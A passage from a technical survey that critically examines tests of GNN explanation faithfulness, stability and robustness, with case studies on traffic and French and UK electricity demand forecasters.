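Fid+ failed to reject at least 95% of the wrong explanations for molecules. Robust Fid− rejected nearly all the wrong explanations for digits but almost none for the coloured nodes. In that task the network counts colours, so deleting edges doesn't affect its counts. Fid− can miss a wrong explanation for a different reason. If the green node stands for "not more blue" and the test keeps only that node, the remaining graph has no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats this as "not more blue" and selects green again, so the explanation passes.

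Azzolin and colleagues designed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) to avoid relying on one kind of alteration. It keeps the explanation R and considers every graph G′ between R and the full graph G:

EST(R, G) = the largest change in the output over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

In the three-sensor example, suppose the explanation contains only B and the test suppresses messages. Keeping B alone changes the forecast by 0.20, to 0.60, and Fid− measures this change. EST also includes the changes from keeping B with A (0.10) and B with C (0.30). Its value is the largest of the three changes, 0.30. The contributions of A and C partly cancel when both disappear, so Fid− underestimates how much the forecast depends on what the explanation left out.

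With three sensors there are only four graphs to try, but the number doubles with each further edge, so in practice EST also samples 50 graphs. This is presumably why it missed about half the wrong explanations for the coloured nodes, where a sampled graph reveals the error only if it changes the majority colour. With more samples, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other tests either did not improve or levelled off at about 17%.

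EST was the only test that never failed badly, though it was not the best in every case. It also helped with networks that had not been manipulated in this way, rejecting 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations for digits, which consisted of background pixels, but only 2.4% of GSAT's, which covered the digit.

EST can reject a sound explanation. It takes the largest change over many incomplete graphs, so a single unfamiliar graph with an arbitrary output is enough to cause a false alarm. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. The low rejection rate for GSAT's digits suggests that false alarms are not inevitable, but nobody has measured how often they occur on a large set of explanations known to be right. They could be common for a forecaster that reacts strongly to missing neighbours.

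EST also doesn't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that already contains everything the network uses, because no extension of such an explanation changes the output. The full graph always passes, since there is nothing left to add. GSAT's explanations for short texts each highlighted the entire text, so EST rejected none of them. A passing score therefore needs to be read alongside the explanation's size. The necessity test with a fixed number of deletions could help detect irrelevant material, although necessity tests did poorly on the wrong explanations.

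### Judging an explanation by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use unfamiliar graphs to test explanations in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They reason that if an explanation identifies the true cause of a class, a network guided by it should predict better when the data change. For each explainer, they look for the connected pattern most common among its explanations and mark every node that matches it. They then train a new network with a penalty on its gradients at the unmarked nodes, which discourages it from using them. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage by which this network outperforms an unguided one on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight.

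Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets. In their main results with GAT, guidance from the annotated correct nodes improved accuracy in every case, by 0.01% to 10.58%. Explanations from eight post-hoc explainers usually helped less, and on the molecules, gradient times input made the network worse under two of the shifts. With GIN, guidance from the correct annotations also sometimes made the network worse.

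Two details weaken the score as a way to rank explainers. On graphs with planted triangles, most explainers scored zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes. This path matched every node, so the penalty applied to none of them and the "guided" network was the same as an ordinary one. The zero scores therefore reflect a failure of the matching step as much as of the explainers. Zhang and colleagues also tested each network on three shifted sets and reported only the largest of the three improvements, which tends to be positive even if guidance has no effect on average.

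The score can also rank an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one. Suppose the stadium in the earlier example closes, so that B no longer predicts jams at V. An explainer that correctly identified the original forecaster's use of B would get a low score, because the network guided by its explanation would fail after the closure. An explainer that identified the road upstream of V would score higher, although the forecaster did not use that road.

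## Whether the same prediction gets the same explanation

Explaining the same prediction twice is a simple check that needs no annotated answer. If the explanations differ, the reason depends on what changed between runs.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random start | Network, graph and prediction | A failed search, or several equally good explanations |
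| The random start of the network's training | Training data and roughly the accuracy | Often a real difference between the networks |
| A few edges or readings | Network, and usually the prediction | A fault, unless the network's computation really changed |
| The input, which the explanation replaces | Network | Scores that depended on the rest of the graph |

### Restarting the explainer

GNNExplainer starts from random mask values. Ying and colleagues report that its search often ends in a local minimum, a mask that no small change can improve, although a better one may exist. Different starting values can therefore lead to different masks for the same prediction.

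Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, with 100 steps per run, and found that the rankings from different runs were often only weakly correlated. They don't give the size of the correlation. In a separate pilot with runs of up to 1,600 steps, they could not confirm that the rankings had settled at any length, and the top-ranked edges still differed substantially between runs.

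The network and the graph are identical in all these runs, so they don't cause the disagreement. Some runs may have failed by ending in a poor local minimum. But in the alarm model where either message is enough, a run that keeps only a and a run that keeps only b have both found a smallest sufficient explanation. Presenting either one as the only explanation would be a mistake. Averaging the masks doesn't help, because scores of 0.5 and 0.5 no longer show that one message is enough. Listing the different explanations and running the network on each one is more informative. If they all preserve the prediction, the network has redundant evidence. If some don't, the searches that produced them failed.

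Plain gradients and integrated gradients have no random start, so repeated runs agree almost exactly. Di Mauro and colleagues note only that nearly tied scores can change order from one machine to another.

### Retraining the network

Suppose traffic sensors A and B always record the same jams. One training run may produce a forecasting network that relies on A, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on B. Faithful explanations of the two networks have to differ, so this disagreement is not evidence against the explainer. Suppressing A's messages in both networks would confirm that they rely on different sensors, because only the first network's forecast should change.

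Some disagreement between retrained networks is less informative. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that self-explaining networks trained with different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to weak penalties on explanation size, which let the networks include unnecessary edges. Their remedy, Explanation Ensemble, combines the scores of several separately trained networks and uses their disagreement to identify unreliable edges.

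Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures* that ensembles can produce contradictory results, and that retraining a network to make its explanations more robust produces a different network from the one the user wanted to explain. They instead use graph curvature, which describes how closely the neighbourhoods of two connected nodes are linked. Their objection is strong when someone has to explain a forecast that a particular network has already made. Averaging the explanations of the two forecasters above would give A and B equal credit, which is wrong for both. The average is more useful for finding which sensors tend to help with forecasting.

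### Slightly different inputs

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, call the explanation E(u) of a node u stable if

D(E(u), E(u′)) ≤ δ

Here u′ is a copy of the node with slightly different features or a few rewired edges, and the change must not affect the prediction. D is the distance between the two explanations, and δ is a very small number.

They also prove upper limits on this distance for three explainers. For plain gradients with respect to a node's features x, the limit is

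‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ γ · ‖x′ − x‖

The factor γ grows with the network's weights, so gradients may be less stable in networks with large weights. In GraphMask, an edge's gate can change by at most a constant times the change in the vectors of the two nodes it connects. The third limit is for GraphLIME, which scores node features by fitting a simpler model to the node's neighbourhood. In the experiments, the measured values never exceeded the limits.

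The limit for gradients nevertheless seems too optimistic for networks with ReLU functions, whose slope jumps at zero. The first alarm model, min(1, a + b), can be built with a single ReLU. If both messages are 0.49, the output is 0.98 and the gradient for each message is 1. If both are 0.51, the output is 1 and the gradients are 0. The gradients make this jump however close the two inputs are, as long as they lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Occlusion gives each message a score of 0.49 in both cases, so it is far more stable here.

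Agarwal and colleagues also compared explainers against randomly chosen edges. Each explanation kept the top 25% of edges or features. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the network's class probabilities for the full input and its class probabilities for the explanation. The average is taken over the node and altered copies of it. The table shows results for the edge-based methods on a credit dataset and a citation network. Lower values are better throughout.

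| Method | Credit: instability | Credit: unfaithfulness | Citations: instability | Citations: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.381 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

Two independent random selections of a quarter of the edges disagree on 37.5% of all edges on average (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so GNNExplainer's explanations before and after a small change agreed about as well as two random ones would. Some of the disagreement may come from the explainer's random start, which can change the explanation even when the input stays the same. Running the explainer twice on the unchanged node would show how much.

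An explanation should sometimes change even when the prediction barely does. Suppose a model's forecast for node V is the highest reading among V's neighbours, and the readings are 1.00 at A and 1.01 at B. The forecast comes from B. If A's reading rises to 1.02, the forecast rises by only 0.01 but now comes from A, so an explainer that still named B would be wrong, even though its explanation was stable.

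Agarwal and colleagues allow for such changes in a related definition for sensitive attributes like gender. If changing the attribute changes the prediction, the explanation should change too. But the score they report is the distance between the two explanations, with lower values counted as better. An explainer that correctly shows how a biased network treats the two cases differently therefore gets a worse score.

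### Guaranteeing part of an explanation

Small changes to a graph can substantially alter an explanation without changing the prediction, and someone could make such changes on purpose. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* that two earlier defences did not withstand stronger attacks. Their method, XGNNCert, guarantees a minimum overlap between the explanations before and after an attack, as long as the attack changes no more than a calculated number of edges.

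XGNNCert uses a fixed rule to assign every possible pair of nodes to one of T groups. For each group, it builds a new graph from the real edges in that group, then adds all possible edges, real or not, from a random selection of the other groups, usually 20% to 40% of them. The added edges do not depend on the real graph, so adding or deleting one real edge affects only one of the T new graphs.

The network classifies each new graph, and the majority prediction becomes the class. An explainer then scores the edges of every graph whose prediction matches the majority, and an edge gets one vote for each graph in which it is among the highest-scoring. The real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

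Suppose 22 of 30 graphs vote for "congestion". Changing six edges can switch at most six votes, which leaves a majority of 16 to 14, so the prediction stays the same. A similar count limits how much the votes for each edge can change. On artificial graphs containing a house-shaped motif, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five annotated edges would remain in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edge changes.

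This guarantee still allows three of the five edges to disappear. It also applies to the majority vote over the new graphs, not to an explanation of the network's ordinary prediction on the original graph. The groups depend on how the nodes are numbered, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that renumbering the same graph can change the result. For a traffic forecaster, the more serious gap is that the guarantee covers added and deleted edges but not changes in the readings, which differ at every time step.

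### Feeding an explanation back in

A self-explaining network can take its own explanation as a new input. If the explanation contains what the network relied on, the network should give the edges similar scores the second time, but often it does not. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this self-inconsistency in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, and measure it as the difference between the two sets of scores.

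The direct cause is message passing. The network computes an edge's score from the vectors of its two end nodes, and these vectors depend on messages from the neighbourhood. The explanation weakens the low-scoring edges, which changes the messages and therefore the scores.

This doesn't explain why annotated edges tend to keep their scores while some other edges do not. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a lasting signal that they are important or unimportant, based on the features of their end nodes. The remaining edges lack this signal, so their scores depend mostly on their surroundings.

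To test this, Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with weaker and stronger penalties on explanation size, and measured how closely changes in each edge's score correlated with changes in neighbouring edges' scores. With a weak penalty, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges. With the strongest penalty, the correlation for important edges could be even higher, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. They conclude that too strong a penalty deprives even important edges of a stable signal. The results fit the hypothesis, but a network that has partly failed to learn its task may be unstable for other reasons. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the signals from the edges' behaviour and have not proved the cause.

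Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge whose score changes between the first pass (m₁) and the second (m₂):

m̃ = max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁)

The setting η controls the strength of the correction, and values of 0.5 or 1 generally worked well. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.85 and then 0.45, while an important one scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With η at 1, their corrected scores are 0.51 and 0.78, so the important edge now ranks first.

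Tai and colleagues tested the correction on GAT, GSAT, SMGNN and a fourth self-explaining network, CAL, using four datasets and a GIN as the underlying architecture. Agreement with the annotated edges, measured by AUC, improved in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was for GAT on a dataset of molecules with benzene rings, where the AUC rose from 83.5 to 87.4. Many of the other gains were small because the AUC was already above 98. With two other architectures, the correction slightly lowered GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs. Sufficiency results were mixed.

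The second pass adds 4–6% to the running time, whereas an ensemble of five networks adds about 400%. Combining the two methods worked better than the ensemble alone, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. If an irrelevant edge gets a high score every time, neither method detects it.

### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Explanation Reliable*, propose attaching a confidence score to each explanation. Their method, ConfExplainer, is meant for graphs unlike the training data, where an explainer may fail without visible signs. Like GSAT, it builds on the information bottleneck, which favours selecting the part of the graph that retains information about the prediction and little else. ConfExplainer adds a confidence constraint to this objective and uses a confidence module to estimate how reliable each explanation is.

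Such a score applies to one explanation of one network. It doesn't indicate whether the prediction is correct or whether an equally accurate network would use the same edges. The score is also an estimate, so it could be unreliable on unfamiliar graphs. A user could check it on tasks where the correct edges are known. Explanations with higher confidence should contain more of those edges.

The *Experimental Survey* uses the similar term "explanation confidence" for something else, a version of the sufficiency score.

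### Stable but unfaithful

Edge weights are a perfectly stable explanation of the three-sensor forecaster because they rank A first in every run, whatever the readings are, even when B contributes twice as much. Any ranking that ignores the readings has the same advantage in a stability test.

Learned explanations can also be stable for the wrong reason. If an explanation encodes only the predicted class, as the green and violet nodes do in the colour-counting task, small changes that preserve the prediction will not alter it. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such explanations can be optimal under the information-bottleneck objective for some classification tasks.

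In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, GraphMask was the most stable explainer on both datasets in the table. It was also the most faithful on the credit data but the least faithful on the citation network, a difference that could not be seen from its stability alone.

Training a network to be self-consistent can make its explanations worse. Tai and colleagues report that this training raised the average edge score to 99.99% of the maximum in a GAT that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, so the explanation was practically the whole molecule. Using only the explanation never changed the predicted class, but the AUC against the annotated edges fell from 91.7 to 81.8. Adding a penalty on the size of the explanation reduced the average score to 9.6% and raised the AUC to 98.3.

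## Forecasts of traffic and electricity demand

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify molecules, articles or artificial graphs. A forecasting network produces numbers instead of classes, can often predict well from a node's own past, and uses edges that a modeller derived from distances or correlations. These differences change what an edge score measures. They also raise the question of whether the network uses a node's neighbours at all, which hardly arises for molecules.

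### Many outputs and one strong input

*GraphToolbox* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 types of graph layer on French electricity demand. Each model uses the data available at midnight to forecast demand in 12 regions for each of the next 48 half-hours, which makes 576 numbers. An explanation has to specify which of these numbers it concerns, because a link between two regions may matter at 8 a.m. but not at noon. The link may also raise one region's forecast and lower another's, and these effects can cancel out in the national total.

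Accuracy also depends on whether the target is a region or the national total. One of the graph models had a lower error than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that uses no graph, in every region. But its root mean squared error (RMSE) for the national total was higher, at 881 megawatts (MW) compared with 804 MW for XGBoost, because its regional errors cancelled less when added up.

A region's forecast usually depends far more on its own history than on that of its neighbours. In one attention network, Campagne and colleagues replaced the inputs of one region at a time with their average over the year. Replacing a region's own inputs changed its forecast by 662 MW on average, compared with 27 to 146 MW for a neighbour's inputs and about 10 MW for those of a region two edges away. An explainer that scores only the edges between regions therefore explains only a small part of the forecast.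 If it also rescales its scores to sum to one, the user cannot see how small that part is.

One version of the French graph joins only nearby regions, which leaves 28 of the 132 possible directed links. Another uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which measures how similar two series are after stretching them in time, and keeps 130 of the 132. Only eight of the layers that Campagne and colleagues describe use the edge weights. The others use only whether an edge exists, so on the DTW graph they treat almost every region as a neighbour of every other. For these layers the gradient with respect to an edge weight is zero, so a gradient method has to put a gate on the message instead.

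### A change in the forecast or a change in the error

For a classifier, fidelity is usually the drop in a class probability. For a forecaster, there are two natural replacements. Let S be the edges to remove and y the value that sensors later record:

change in forecast = |f(G) − f(G without S)|

change in error = |y − f(G without S)| − |y − f(G)|

In the three-sensor example, suppressing B's message lowers the forecast for V from 68 to 62 km/h. How this changes the forecast error depends on the actual speed at V.

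| Speed later recorded at V | Error with B | Error without B | Change in forecast | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 8 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| 65 km/h | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 70 km/h | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The forecaster used B in the same way in all three cases. Only the change in forecast reflects this, and a user can compute it as soon as the forecast appears. The change in error measures whether using B helped. Its size cannot exceed that of the change in forecast, so a large change in error proves that the forecaster used the edge, but a change near zero doesn't show whether it did. If B's message worsens forecasts as often as it improves them, the average change in error is about zero even though B changes every forecast.

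Sufficiency scores also look better than they should when a forecast depends mostly on a node's own past values. If a forecast is 68 km/h with all neighbours and 67 km/h with none, an explanation with no edges has a Fid− of only 1 km/h, which looks excellent. A user should therefore always compare an explanation's score with that of the empty explanation.

In *Explainable Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, Tang, Xia and Huang (2023) adapted fidelity and sparsity to forecasts of traffic and crime because no dataset with known explanations was available. Their self-explaining network, STExplainer, uses one graph that joins places and another that joins all the time steps. Like GSAT, it samples edges under an information-bottleneck objective, in this case from both graphs, and predicts from the sample. They report that it was more accurate than the alternatives and scored better on both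 explanation measures. They describe the best subgraph as the one that contributes most to the model's predictions, but define it by its mutual information with the true future value. People often want an explanation when a forecast is wrong, and in those cases the subgraph that fits the definition may not be the one that contributed most to the prediction.

Other traffic studies have mainly looked for patterns in explainers' output. In *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, Li, Chen and Jin summarise two. García-Sigüenza and colleagues (2023) applied several explanation methods to a recurrent graph network and concluded that the network uses simpler information when traffic is light and richer information as flow increases. Tygesen and colleagues (2023) trained a model to infer its own graph of interactions and found that the graph directs information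 towards congested places, however far apart they are. Both findings are plausible, but Li, Chen and Jin wanted a quantity they could compare with measurements.

### A gate on the neighbours' share

Their starting point was ST-MetaNet, which has an encoder and a decoder, like DCRNN. Each part has one graph attention layer between two recurrent layers. In their fixed version, one learned number sets how much of a sensor's new state comes from its neighbours, and this number is the same for all sensors at all times. Li, Chen and Jin replaced it with a gate ρ, which the network computes separately for every sensor and time step:

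h̄ = (1 − ρ) · h + ρ · h̃

ρ = σ( g(h̃, h) )

Here h is the sensor's own state, h̃ combines its neighbours' states using attention weights, and h̄ is the updated state. The function g is a small trained network, and σ is again the sigmoid. At ρ = 0 the update ignores the neighbours, and at ρ = 1 it discards the sensor's own state. The gate covers all the neighbours together, so it cannot rank edges. Also, ρ is the neighbours' share of the updated state, which can differ from their share of the forecast. If h and h̃ were equal, for example, changing ρ would not change the forecast.

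The data come from 498 detectors on England's main roads during 2019. The network uses six hours of readings, in 30-minute steps, to predict the number of vehicles and their speed in the next step. Each detector's stretch of road is a node, and two stretches share an edge if they meet at a junction. A node has about five neighbours in each direction.

Li, Chen and Jin compared the average encoder gate with the flow recorded at each sensor at the time of the forecast. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that sensors with more traffic always have a larger gate.

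| Time of forecast | Correlation, Monday | Correlation, Sunday | Mean gate, Monday | Mean gate, Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:44 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| 09:44 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.390 | 0.376 |
| 15:44 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 21:44 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.417 | 0.406 |

For comparison, the gate's correlation with distance from London was at most 0.19, positive or negative. The gate also followed the daily cycle within the six hours of history. For the Monday forecast at 21:44, it was largest for the readings at 18:44, near the evening peak, rather than the most recent ones. Differences between the two days were small, at most 0.014 on average, and were clearest when the six hours included a weekday peak.

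These correlations fit the idea that busy roads depend more on adjacent ones, but don't establish it. The gate takes the sensor's own state as an input, and that state contains the sensor's recent traffic. Li, Chen and Jin acknowledge that a gate that rose only with a sensor's own volume would produce the same correlations. A more direct test would suppress the neighbours' messages and check whether forecasts change more for busy sensors than for quiet ones.

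### Closing a gate and removing a layer

They also trained the network with a penalty on the gate:

loss = forecast error + λ · (mean gate value)

Increasing λ raises the penalty for using the neighbours. The experiments covered 16 values from 0 to 10,000. The errors below are mean absolute errors, and the gate values are averages for one Sunday.

| Penalty λ | Encoder gate | Decoder gate | Volume error (vehicles per hour) | Speed error (miles per hour) |
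|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.386 | 0.325 | 124.3 | 1.550 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.089 | 118.1 | 1.564 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 118.3 | 1.569 |

Volume forecasts were most accurate when the encoder gate was almost closed, but speed forecasts got slightly worse. Without the penalty, letting the gate vary did not improve volume forecasts over using one fixed number per graph, which gave an error of 124.2. The improvement from the penalty also appeared with 60-minute steps, but was almost absent with steps of 15 or 180 minutes.

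Li, Chen and Jin explain the difference between volume and speed by noting that vehicles leaving one stretch of road have to enter the next, so neighbours directly indicate volume but not speed. This seems to imply the opposite difference, because if neighbours are especially informative about volume, restricting access to them should harm volume forecasts more.

At the largest penalty the volume error reached 145.5, which the paper attributes to the loss of information the model needs. But both gates were already almost closed at λ = 1, when the error was 118.3, and a network with no graph layers had an error of only 127.8. Most of the later increase therefore probably comes from the large penalty disrupting training.

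To find out which layers the forecaster needs, they removed one or both graph layers and retrained it. They did this with both the logistic gate and a clipped gate, which can reach exactly zero. The table shows the volume error for four time-step lengths.

| Gate | Graph layers removed | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | None | 113.1 | 124.3 | 141.7 | 161.0 |
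| Logistic | Encoder | 118.3 | 118.3 | 136.1 | 159.6 |
| Logistic | Decoder | 110.3 | 117.8 | 131.8 | not run |
| Clipped | None | 111.0 | 116.0 | 148.0 | 159.6 |
| Clipped | Encoder | 113.1 | 119.9 | 152.7 | 162.9 |
| Clipped | Decoder | 113.4 | 120.5 | 133.4 | 163.2 |
| No gate | Both | 117.5 | 127.8 | 137.4 | 169.8 |

With 30-minute steps and the logistic gate, removing either layer alone lowered the error by about 6, but removing both raised it from 124.3 to 127.8. Li, Chen and Jin conclude that the two layers can largely replace each other. One exchange of information seems to be enough, and a second is slightly harmful. With the clipped gate, however, removing either layer alone raised the error by about 4.

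These differences are uncertain because each network was trained only once, and training stopped before the error had settled. Over the last five checks on the validation data, the error of a single run had a standard deviation of at least 4 vehicles per hour, so Li, Chen and Jin treat differences smaller than about 4 as uninterpretable. The increase from 124.3 to 127.8 is below that limit, but the gap between removing one layer and removing both is well above it. With 60-minute steps, the network without graph layers was more accurate than the full network with either gate. This makes the evidence that the forecaster needs data from neighbouring nodes weaker than the 30-minute summary suggests.

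At λ = 1, with both gates almost closed, the error was 118.3, compared with 127.8 when both layers were removed. An almost closed gate is therefore not equivalent to a removed layer. Li, Chen and Jin suggest that the network exchanged information between sensors before the gates closed, and that this early training shaped its other parameters. Setting both gates to exactly zero in the trained network, without retraining, would show whether it still uses the little information that passes through them. If the error stayed at 118.3, the advantage would have to come from training.

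The order in which the gates close does not show which layer matters more either. The encoder gate closed first, but twelve of every thirteen values in the penalty belong to the encoder, because it processes twelve time steps and the decoder only one. The ablation is also inconclusive, because the errors after removing one layer or the other differ by only 0.55.

Li, Chen and Jin did not run GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or GraphMask on these networks, so it remains unknown whether edge scores would have agreed better with the ablation.

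### Masks and attention on French regions

A map of edge masks can easily suggest an explanation, as an early application to load forecasting shows. In *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks to Forecast Electricity Consumption*, Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2024) ran GNNExplainer on forecasts for the 12 French regions. They computed a mask for every half-hour of a day and mapped the sum. The map showed strong links along the Atlantic coast, except in Brittany, and between Normandy, Hauts-de-France and Île-de-France. Masks from four months looked similar. Campagne and colleagues concluded that a region's own inputs matter less than they had assumed, and suggested using such maps to correct the input graph.

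No deletion test supports this reading. The map shows the mask multiplied by the edge weights, which decrease with distance. If the mask values had stayed near 0.5, as they tend to with GNNExplainer's original settings, the map would mostly reproduce the distances between regions.

The study also reported that neighbours made the forecasts far more accurate. A GCN with the distance graph had an error of 1,452 MW, compared with 3,949 MW for one without neighbours. But the selected version without neighbours had 12 layers and only six passes of training, while the one with the distance graph had three layers and 293 passes. A third GCN, which used a different graph but also had 12 layers and six passes, did even worse, at 4,210 MW. Most of the gap is therefore more likely due to poor training than to the missing neighbours.

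In *Plugging Attention into Power Grids* (Campagne, Zehavi and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group examined attention weights, noting that these do not show causal influence. They found that the weights form clusters that roughly match the seasons. The network computes its attention weights from inputs that include the weather and recent demand, so seasonal clusters would appear whether or not the weights reflected the influence of one region on another.

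*GraphToolbox* examines the weights more closely. In a GAT, the raw score for a message from region j to region i is

score(j→i) = LeakyReLU( u(j) + v(i) )

where u(j) depends only on the sender and v(i) only on the receiver. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. If all the sums for a receiver have the same sign, v(i) shifts every score by the same amount and cancels out in the softmax. For example, if three senders have u values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a receiver with v = 0.5 and also for one with v = 3.

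On the DTW graph, ten of the 12 regions are connected to all the others, so they have the same set of senders. Campagne and colleagues found that the trained GAT gave all ten regions the same weights, to within 0.00000004, on every day of the test year. A map of these 120 weights, which include each region's link to itself, would therefore contain only 12 different numbers. GATv2 was designed to let each receiver rank its senders differently, but the sender alone still explained 94% of the variation in its weights. When the researchers gave the attention layer the DTW weights as an extra input, the attention weights became specific to each pair but largely followed the DTW weights, with rank correlations above 0.8. The forecasts did not improve.

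The graph of nearby regions allows a fairer test because the neighbourhoods differ. Campagne and colleagues compared each neighbour's share of the attention with its share of the occlusion effect, again measured by replacing inputs with their yearly average. They left out the four regions with only one neighbour, because that neighbour's attention share is always 1. For the remaining 24 edges, the rank correlation was 0.69 over the year, but it ranged from 0.26 in winter to 0.81 in summer.

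Attention is therefore a rough guide to which neighbours affect the forecast in this network, at least outside winter. The comparison averages over three training runs. The attention rankings hardly differed between runs, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but the correlations for the occlusion effects ranged from 0.03 to 0.89. Someone who looked only at attention would wrongly conclude that the network relied on the same neighbours in every run. The networks from these runs had errors of 1,100 to 1,238 MW, compared with 881 MW for the most accurate graph model in the benchmark.

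### Separating the graph from shared training

A graph forecaster can outperform separate models for each node without using its edges, because it trains one set of parameters on the data from all nodes. Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, separate the effect of sharing parameters from the effect of the edges by training four models. The first has a separate network for each node. The second is a single network that all nodes share, but it uses only each node's own inputs. The third is the GNN with its edges removed before training, and the fourth is the complete GNN.

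They applied the protocol to 500 low-voltage feeders (local supply lines) in the UK and to 319 electricity customers. They kept the training periods short to test whether neighbours can make up for a lack of history. The errors below are RMSEs after dividing each series by its standard deviation.

| Model | Feeders, 30 hours | Feeders, 10 days | Customers, 11 days | Customers, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
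| Separate network for each node | 1.051 | 0.896 | 0.303 | 0.278 |
| Shared network, own inputs only | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| GNN without edges | 0.889 | 0.794 | 0.283 | 0.280 |
| GNN with edges | 0.881 | 0.775 | 0.278 | 0.275 |

On the feeders, sharing parameters accounts for 84% of the GNN's advantage over separate networks with 30 hours of data, and 78% with 10 days. The edges account for only 5% and 16%. The separate networks are a weak baseline, since those trained on 30 hours of data were less accurate than repeating past demand. Sharing still accounts for 63% and 71% of the GNN's advantage over a linear model for each feeder.

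For the customers, the gain from the edges could be zero, given the differences between training runs. With 11 days of data, giving the separate networks the average of their neighbours' inputs raised the error from 0.303 to 0.320. The extra inputs add parameters, and 11 days may be too little data to estimate them.

Campagne and colleagues also rewired the graph so that each node kept the same number of neighbours but had different ones. For the GNN on the feeders, rewiring removed about half of the gain from the edges in the 30-hour test and 93% in the 10-day test, so it mattered which feeders were neighbours. The separate networks, however, got 98% of the benefit of the real neighbours from averages over arbitrary ones in one test, and 71% in the other. For such a model, ranking individual edges would mean little, because almost any other feeders would have worked nearly as well.

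These results are specific to these data. The feeder results cover two weeks in February, and the graph for the 30-hour test came from a longer record than the models were trained on. Estimating the graph from the same 30 hours doubled the gain from the edges. In artificial data, neighbours helped when each node's temperature reading was noisy, because averaging over neighbours reduces noise, but not when the readings were exact. These studies used the weather that occurred, but a real forecaster uses predicted weather, so neighbours could be more useful in practice.

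Campagne and colleagues did not run the full protocol on the French regions, but *GraphToolbox* includes part of it. Ten graph models had an average error of 951 MW with the DTW graph and 984 MW with no links between regions. Eight of the ten had lower errors with the links. The average gain of 33 MW is close to the standard deviation of 31 MW between five training runs of one such model.

Some networks described as GNNs don't use neighbours. When the settings search for a GAT on the French data included the choice of graph, it selected the version with no links between regions, and the error fell from 923 to 896 MW. On the UK feeders, the search selected ChebConv, another type of graph layer, in a setting where it passes no messages, and its accuracy was still close to that of several models that do. Every edge score for either forecaster should be zero, but an explainer that rescales its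 scores, or a mask search that stops near its starting values, could still produce a convincing map.

### From using neighbours to scoring edges

It makes sense to check whether a forecaster uses information from neighbouring nodes before asking which edges it uses. The simplest test is to suppress all messages between different nodes in the trained network and measure how much the forecasts change. Removing the messages together matters because removing only one of two redundant neighbours may leave the forecast unchanged, as in the alarm model, where either message is enough. The test should average absolute changes over many forecasts, separately for each horizon, since positive and negative effects can cancel in a single forecast or over time. If the average change is tiny compared with the usual forecast error, an edge ranking would only order negligible effects.

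This test describes the existing forecaster, which may rely on neighbours it doesn't need. Someone deciding whether to maintain the graph should also retrain the network without edges, using several random seeds, and compare the errors. The comparison should also include a model without a graph that shares its parameters across nodes. Suppression alone is not enough to decide whether to maintain the graph, because closing the gates and removing the layers led to different errors on the English road data.

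If the edges reduce the error, training on a rewired graph shows whether the particular neighbours matter. If arbitrary neighbours work equally well, the model probably uses them as a general indicator of traffic or demand, and a high score for one link is weak evidence that the link itself matters.

Edge scores become informative after these checks. The user should compute them for a stated node and horizon, then suppress the highest-scoring edges and see whether that forecast changes as the scores imply. Claims about which links are generally useful for forecasting should be based on several trained networks, because the French results show that a neighbour's effect can vary greatly between training runs.

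## Weather forecasts

In a traffic or electricity graph, the nodes at both ends of an edge are real places with their own data. Graph weather models instead pass messages through a mesh that the modellers added for the computation. A score for a mesh edge has no direct physical counterpart, so most studies attribute a forecast to locations, variables or observations. Researchers can then compare these attributions with what they know about how air moves.

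### Encoder, mesh and decoder

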